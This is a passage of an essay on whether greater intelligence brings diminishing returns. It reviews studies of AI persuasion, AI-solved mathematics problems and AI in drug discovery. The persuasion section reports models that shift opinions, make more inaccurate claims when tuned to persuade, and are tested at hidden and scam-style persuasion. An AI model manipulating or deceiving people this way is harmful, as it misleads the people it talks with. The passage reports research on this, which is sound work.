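| Tailoring the argument to the listener | 0.4 |

Making models larger brings steeply diminishing returns in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 12 points. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, another 10 points would take about two million times as much. But size is only a rough guide to ability, and the two versions of GPT-4o show that a model can become much more persuasive without getting larger.

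Experiments with newer models give some further evidence that abler models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, four models raised support for a pro-immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, while a human campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study with an older model had found no difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign ads. However, the video lasted a minute at most, so people spent more time with the chatbots.

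In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models from three companies and retested xAI's Grok 4, which allows a rough comparison with the older models. Relative to Grok 4, the new Claude and GPT models did about 4 percentage points better than their predecessors, and the new Gemini about 1 point better. Differences this small could be chance, and the researchers chose the arguments differently in the second experiment. Telling the models to use facts made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, so the instruction that worked best in the British study doesn't work for every model.

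*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of testing persuasion and finds that more capable models score higher on most of them. However, a model that scores well at rational persuasion doesn't necessarily score well at manipulation.

### Where people fall on the curve

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports that GPT-4 won 64% of the debates and was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. Both figures express the same result, since odds of 1.81 to 1 are a 64% chance. The result applies to debates in which GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, and without those details it had no clear advantage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting, which is reasonable because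 tailoring added so little in the much larger British study.

Salvi's human debaters were ordinary participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger ones. The recruits included elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were texting with a person or an AI.

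| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinions by about 13 points. The earlier British results help to compare people with older models, although the issues and instructions differed. Random workers shifted opinions less than a small open model from 2024, which shifted them by about 6 points. Elite debaters matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 8.6 points.

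None of the 275 people beat the AI average. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, and persuaders within the same group typically differed by less than a point. As with Hanania's example of hard problems, flat returns to skill among people did not show how much improvement was possible. Someone who compared debaters only with one another might have concluded that skill hardly matters and that no one could do much better.

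Most of AI's lead came from speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters, who were the best human persuaders, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right, because they allowed people to work in teams with simple tools, while the debaters argued alone and could not paste in prepared text. A team with a good file of prepared answers might close much of the gap.

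### How much further listeners could move

Longer replies will soon stop being more persuasive, because people have limited time to read them. At 294 words per reply, a typical conversation contained about 1,900 words from the AI. Reading that at 240 words a minute takes eight of the conversation's 14 minutes. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so if tripling them from 12 to 37 added about 4 points, adding another 4 would take about 114 claims. Few people could read that many in 14 minutes.

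A more persuasive model would therefore need better claims or more of the listener's time. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, suggests that which claims a model makes matters, as well as how many. Asking the AI to be as brief as possible cut its messages roughly in half but very probably preserved at least half of their effect. Forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterargument sharply weakened the effect.

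Survey scales also make the curve look flatter than it is. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points toward agreement, however good the argument. In the expert study, AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly skeptical and 3.7 among those who already leaned toward agreement. The 2025 study estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points overall but by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

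Fixed beliefs are a more serious limit. In experiments before three national elections, chatbots argued for one of the leading candidates. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, they moved voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. In the United States, they moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters only 1.5 points toward Trump. Americans had heard about Trump for years, so chatbots probably had little new to tell them.

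Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person, so the human persuaders had not moved listeners as far as they could be moved. The people who still didn't support it may have been impossible to persuade, or they may have needed an argument that no current model would find. The 2025 study mentions theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade them, but its data do not show where any such limit lies.

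### Claims that are false

In the 2025 study, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, compared with about 70% in the most persuasive combinations. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Lying doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The expert study found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that listeners could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. Listeners with time to check the claims might be much harder to persuade, so results from a 14-minute chat may overstate how well the same arguments would work on them.

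### From opinions to acts

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the models to argue the issue with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

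The signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause, so plotting opinion change against model ability doesn't show how much better abler models are at getting people to act. When the experimenters asked for effort instead, by letting people click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks.

In one test in the expert study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after texting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Claude increased donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence. This is a large lead over trained people, but £1 is a small sacrifice, and a donor who cares about children isn't acting against their own interest.

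Romance scams are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Americans reported losing more than $1 billion to them in 2023, often after weeks of affectionate messages. So some people can be moved much further than any survey experiment has moved people. In a small study of this kind of extended messaging, Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) found that AI got 46% of participants to comply with a request, while human operators got 18%. The request was harmless, so the study doesn't settle the prediction, but it is evidence against the idea that AI's advantage is limited to policy arguments.

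### Months of contact

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the voter experiments, about a third remained after a month in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). When participants in the expert study were surveyed again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points, but its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

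Repeated conversations might prevent this fading. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated, hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

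Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. The result is strong evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about what months of contact could achieve, because the chatbot had to wait for an opening and many people seldom discuss economic policy. A scammer or a trusted AI adviser could raise the subject every day. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had no time to fade.

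### Getting people to listen

In a real campaign, the number of people persuaded is the number contacted, times the share who reply, times the share of repliers who change their minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent more than 3 million texts in the 2026 election cycle, which led to about 35,000 conversations. If one in 25 of those people switched sides, as in the American voter experiment, the firm would have won over about 1,400. A chatbot that persuaded everyone who replied would still have won over about 1% of the people it texted.

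AI makes persuasion only modestly cheaper because campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Foreign influence operations also had trouble reaching people. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three China-linked groups of accounts that drew attention mostly from one another before the 2026 midterms.

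Getting people's attention depends partly on skill, since a better opening message would get more replies. The experiments provide little evidence of how much better that message could be, because participants were paid to take part. Someone who can cheaply send messages to millions of people doesn't need superhuman skill to persuade a large number of them.

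## Mathematics and algorithms: results that people had not reached

Mathematicians need little besides time to think, whereas persuasion also requires listeners and forecasting requires news. Mathematics is therefore a better measure than most fields of the return to thinking alone. Mathematicians also keep track of open problems that many able people have tried and failed to solve. When a machine solves one of these, we learn that the whole profession, even with its libraries and computers, had not reached the limit of what was possible on that problem.

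In 2025 AI seldom got that far. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of the improvements within months. The problems that AI settled in 2026 had resisted much longer efforts:

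| Problem | Posed | Result in 2026 | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | False in three or more dimensions (July) | Claude Fable 5, prompted by Levent Alpöge |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 2000, about 19th-century equations | Smooth flows can break down (September) | An internal OpenAI model |
| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | 1990s and 2000s | False (October) | Claude |
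| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True (November) | Alpöge and Claude |

### A short formula that nobody had written down

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new position using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squashes space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, which means the map never flattens or folds space locally, then another polynomial map must undo it. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, Ludwig Kraus proposed this for two dimensions in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians later offered proofs that contained subtle errors.

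On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample from the company's model Claude Fable 5. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
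- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet anyone can check by hand that it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

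The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, called the counterexample a significant achievement for AI, but exactly the kind of result to expect from it. He said that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. That can't be the whole explanation, because no computer could check every candidate. The three formulas have degrees 7, 6 and 4, and general formulas of those degrees have 239 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ maps to check.

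The map has a hidden symmetry. Doubling x, halving y and quartering z only multiplies the three results by 1/4, 1/2 and 2. In a map with that symmetry, at most 20 of the 239 coefficients can be nonzero, which makes the search far smaller. Faster computing would therefore have helped only once a person or program had a good idea of where to look, and people had fast computers for decades without finding the right place.

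### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis in effect limits how wrong that formula can be. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where this function equals zero has real part 1/2. There are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10²⁰, and if Riemann was right, the formula misses that count by at most about 18 billion, or less than one part in 100 million.

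AI approached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

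Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the work took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. By the end, Claude was using mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example from Alpöge's account, in which Claude suggested how long to make a chain of operations called theta lifts.

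Mathematicians can't yet say how much of the proof is new, because it runs to 17 million lines. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell whether the proof uses deep new theory or existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating thinks that, at first glance, its ingredients are completely different from those of the quasi-Riemann proof.

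Researchers have had longer to study that earlier proof, and they found many familiar ideas in it. Keating says people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or "mental capacity" to combine them. This supports Towell's argument that a notebook does not make up for a narrow working memory, since any mathematician could have looked up the ideas in the literature, but nobody had put them together.

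Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Either Claude and Alpöge found one, or the existing tools could do much more than the people who knew them best had realized, so people had room to improve in either case.

However, the theorem may have been within reach of an unaided human. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a 900-page draft proof that mathematicians are still checking, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI, and his former doctoral adviser Brian Conrad considered the draft credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If the proof holds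 up, the clearest difference is that the team of Alpöge and Claude worked about a hundred times faster than Masullo.

### Four thousand attempts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Problems asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, and in September an internal OpenAI model proved that it can. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a finite-time blowup in a fluid acted on by an outside force, which means that some quantity in the flow grows without limit within a finite time. Only one Millennium Problem had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

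People had already done some of the groundwork. In 2013, according to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used a simpler set of equations to simulate a fluid in a cylinder, and the fluid seemed to break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof when OpenAI announced its own, and they published a stronger result in November.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then gave a single model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with the same standard prompt. The model produced 722 manuscripts, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. By one ranking, the manuscripts settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

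A mathematician who spent six months on each of 4,000 problems would need 2,000 years, so much of the model's success came from the number of problems it tried. It failed on most of them. Modest odds of success are enough when each attempt takes little time and a right answer is easy to recognize, as in the earlier example of a reasoner with twenty tries at one puzzle. But the number of problems can't explain all of the success, because specialists had already spent far more than three hours on many of them.

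### An algorithm built from old parts

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method checks, for each pair, whether the number that would bring the total to zero is also on the list. There are about n²/2 pairs, so a list twice as long takes four times as much work. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, such as the junctions on a road map. The standard methods take about n³ steps for a network of n points.

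Decades of research had made both tasks only slightly faster, without lowering the exponents 2 and 3. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower them, and used this assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (February 2026), Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, still called the 3SUM hypothesis a long-standing barrier.

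Eight months later she helped refute it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about sets. There are N sets on the left and N on the right, all drawn from the same D items, and the task is to count the items shared by each of N²/√D specified left–right pairs. Checking a pair directly takes about D steps, or about N²√D in total. Fast matrix multiplication produces the counts for all N² possible pairs in slightly more than N² steps, but most of those counts are not needed. Claude's algorithm runs a multiplication of this kind and skips the branches that lead only to unneeded counts.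 If N is at least D¹⁸, the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 steps.

The main parts were more than forty years old. The multiplication method comes from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith, who built it on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip branches in this way using other identities, but it didn't work. The savings are too small with most known multiplication methods, but Schönhage's identity is an exception.

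Two of the best-placed people in the world therefore had the right plan and access to every part, but still missed the combination that worked. The eventual success looks more like the result of better search than of an idea people could never have had. It also shows that a long record of failure is unreliable evidence of a ceiling.

### What a better exponent is worth

For a list of a billion numbers, n² is 10¹⁸ steps. Ignoring constants, the new exponent reduces the work by a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1.017. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 32 years with the old method and about six months less with the new one. If the list had as many numbers as there are atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, the new method would be about 16% faster.

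The discovery overturned a central assumption of the field, but its practical return is currently zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants hidden in their formula as enormous, so the new method would be slower on any real list.

The discovery may still lead to something useful, because the exponent can probably be lowered below 1.9992. Any method has to read the list, which takes n steps, and nobody has ruled out a method that takes little more than that. Researchers already knew that about n(log n)² well-chosen comparisons contain enough information to solve 3SUM. For a billion numbers, that is roughly 900 billion comparisons, about a million times fewer than 10¹⁸ steps. Nobody knows how to work out quickly which comparisons to make.

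Cryptography is different because a new result can have immediate consequences. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

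Unlike a sorting program, which is useful even if a faster one exists, an encryption system is useful only as long as attackers can't solve the problem it rests on. Any room to improve on humans at solving that problem therefore endangers the system's users. Usually nobody can prove that such a problem is hard. Cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, but those failures partly reflect the limits of the people who tried. The companies point out that the weaknesses had always existed.

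Even here, thinking is only one input. Every organization that uses the affected systems needs engineers and money to replace them, and a cleverer mathematician can't do much to speed that up.

### The reply that mathematics is a closed world

These results may not carry over to other fields. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess. But most human decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other people. Reliable information about these is limited, so extra reasoning soon brings diminishing returns. For example, crime statistics may show where crime is likely, but no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime, or when, because nobody has data on everyone's feelings and circumstances.

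Results in mathematics count against Chollet's claim that people are already close to the best possible efficiency and can make up most of the remaining difference with external tools. Mathematicians had such tools, and neither missing data nor slow experiments held them back, yet they were still well below what was possible. These results can't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about elections, and Heylighen is right about missing information.

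"Closed world" also covers two properties that don't always occur together. In mathematics, the problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and a computer can check the answer. Anyone can check a weather forecast a week later, but nobody can measure the whole atmosphere when making it. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof contain everything needed to explain it to people, but no program can certify that an explanation makes the proof understandable.

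Missing information lowers the limit on performance, while the lack of a way to check answers only makes it harder for developers to train a machine to approach that limit, as Ord noted. AI is in fact weak at explaining its mathematics, and researchers have complained about the AI-written paper that accompanied the quasi-Riemann proof. Explanation matters a great deal to mathematicians. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported refuting the best-known hypothesis of the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo. He says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the thought process people share along with a solution is often more valuable than the solution.

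### Research without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

Heylighen cites some evidence for such a chasm from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In two case studies, AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. But two cases are few, and Narayanan and Bommasani co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for the chasm.

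Open-ended work is difficult to test. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific research problems, uses another AI model to grade what the agents submit. In early experiments, agents often ended a session before completing their submission, so the benchmark's designers relaunched any agent that stopped too soon. If an agent stops too soon while proving a theorem in Lean, the checker rejects the unfinished proof.

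Even if AI is below human level at open-ended research, we can infer little from that about how much better than people a researcher could be. Scoring a machine's choice of projects against experts' choices couldn't answer this, because a machine with better judgment would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with the experts. Somebody would have to carry out both the rejected and the chosen projects and compare the results.

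## Biology and medicine: when experiments set the pace

Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, a new drug has to be given to patients before anyone can know whether it works. Of the things biology needs besides intelligence, experiments are most often in short supply. This shortage can cause diminishing returns to intelligence long before intelligence itself reaches any limit.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests analyzing the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots. The first of his five limits is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at the same rate however intelligent the researcher is. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists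 have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The others are systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints imposed by people, such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He guesses that it could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

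His main reason for expecting high returns is that major discoveries, often new tools, come about once a year and together arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. But researchers who make one big discovery also get better laboratories and more money, so their later successes don't reflect skill alone.

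### The speed of the slowest step

Suppose a research project takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for experiments. If thinking became instant, the project would still take eight years, so it would go only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster,

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
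|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the first row, thinking ten times faster already brings almost the whole benefit, and no further improvement in speed could matter much.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Most of the thinking had come earlier, in years of research on this type of vaccine.

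In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research budgets, treating research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another. In the extreme version of his model, progress is only as fast as the slowest task. In a milder version, machines of all kinds start with a third of the budget, and making them infinitely productive at the tasks they already do makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. This gain is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first works like Amdahl's law, since removing a third of the work makes the whole 1.5 times as fast. The second comes from spending the saved third of the budget on the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need equipment such as centrifuges, the gain is 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

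Those figures assume that people keep all their current tasks. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of those tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones therefore expects superintelligence to matter enormously in pure mathematics but perhaps only modestly in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work.

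Gautam Mukunda makes the same case from history in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Mukunda expects AI to face a similar limit in curing cancer, because living systems can take years to respond to an experiment. He grants that intelligence might improve researchers' "hit rate", which is a larger concession than it sounds.

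### Saving experiments as well as time

Amdahl's law holds the number of experiments fixed. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds in trials, a company needs ten candidates on average for each approved drug. If choosing candidates better raises the success rate to 20%, the company needs only five.

If the eight years of experiments in the earlier example consist of ten trials in a row, choosing candidates well enough to need only five would cut the experiments to four years. With instant thinking as well, the project would take four years instead of ten, making it 2.5 times as fast. Someone who always chose correctly would still need one trial, lasting 0.8 years, so the project could go at most 12.5 times as fast. If companies test their candidates at the same time, better choices would save money and volunteers more than time.

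In one small example, Anthropic had its Claude models design proteins that stick to chosen targets, an early step toward some drugs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory would need to make about 370 designs to get 100 working proteins, instead of roughly 800. The comparison is rough because some targets are harder than others. Adaptyv, which tested the proteins, judged that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

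Better drugs also need smaller trials. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, since a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But testing for rare side effects takes many patients however well the drug works. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients.

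### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III checks whether the result holds in a large group. According to the review *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. Even if the true rate were 65%, 21 or more of 24 would pass by chance only about 1% of the time.

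Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the choice of projects may be a good one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less common. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that they supplied much of the data themselves.

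AI-designed drugs have succeeded in Phase II about 40% of the time. Several reviews call this rate ordinary, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes an industry average of 29% from the data company PitchBook. It also reports that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the true rate were 29%, four or more successes in ten would occur by chance about a third of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45%, also based on limited data.

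To see how these rates would affect the share of drugs approved, suppose that AI-designed drugs do no better than others after Phase II. Across the industry, about 58% of drugs pass Phase III, and regulators approve about 91% of those.

| | Industry average | Better Phase I only | Better Phases I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I success | 52% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Phase II success | 29% | 29% | 40% |
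| Candidates that become approved drugs | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| Candidates needed per approved drug | 12.6 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Phase II trials needed per approved drug | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

The last column comes close to the doubling in the earlier example, but it depends on the Phase II gain, which is the uncertain one. A better Phase I rate alone would only reduce the number of small safety trials needed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mainly tests the molecule's properties, while Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps treat the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules, but there is less evidence that it understands diseases better. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a slow toll booth that delays fast and slow cars equally.

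The most successful AI-designed drug so far fits this pattern. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in a Phase III trial, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) says the American regulator should decide in mid-March. Both pills block the same protein, so researchers already knew it was a good target, and AI helped to find a better molecule for it.

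Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of biological insight, because AI chose the target too. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity improved more at higher doses. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, calls the result promising but says larger trials are needed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks for other drugs, including one from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that showed limited benefit.

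### Protein structures

Predicting the shapes of proteins is the clearest case of computing replacing laboratory work. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years, and laboratories worldwide had determined about 200,000 in half a century. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Many are accurate enough for biologists to skip or shorten the experiment.

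But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had already determined. AlphaFold could spare researchers later experiments because earlier ones had supplied the data, and probably no reasoner could have done as well with the few structures known in 1975. Researchers who know a protein's shape also still have much to learn about what it does in a living cell. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that even *E. coli*, the best-studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose functions nobody knows.

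### An enzyme system in old data

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that began with a search of existing data. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an odd version of the enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis.

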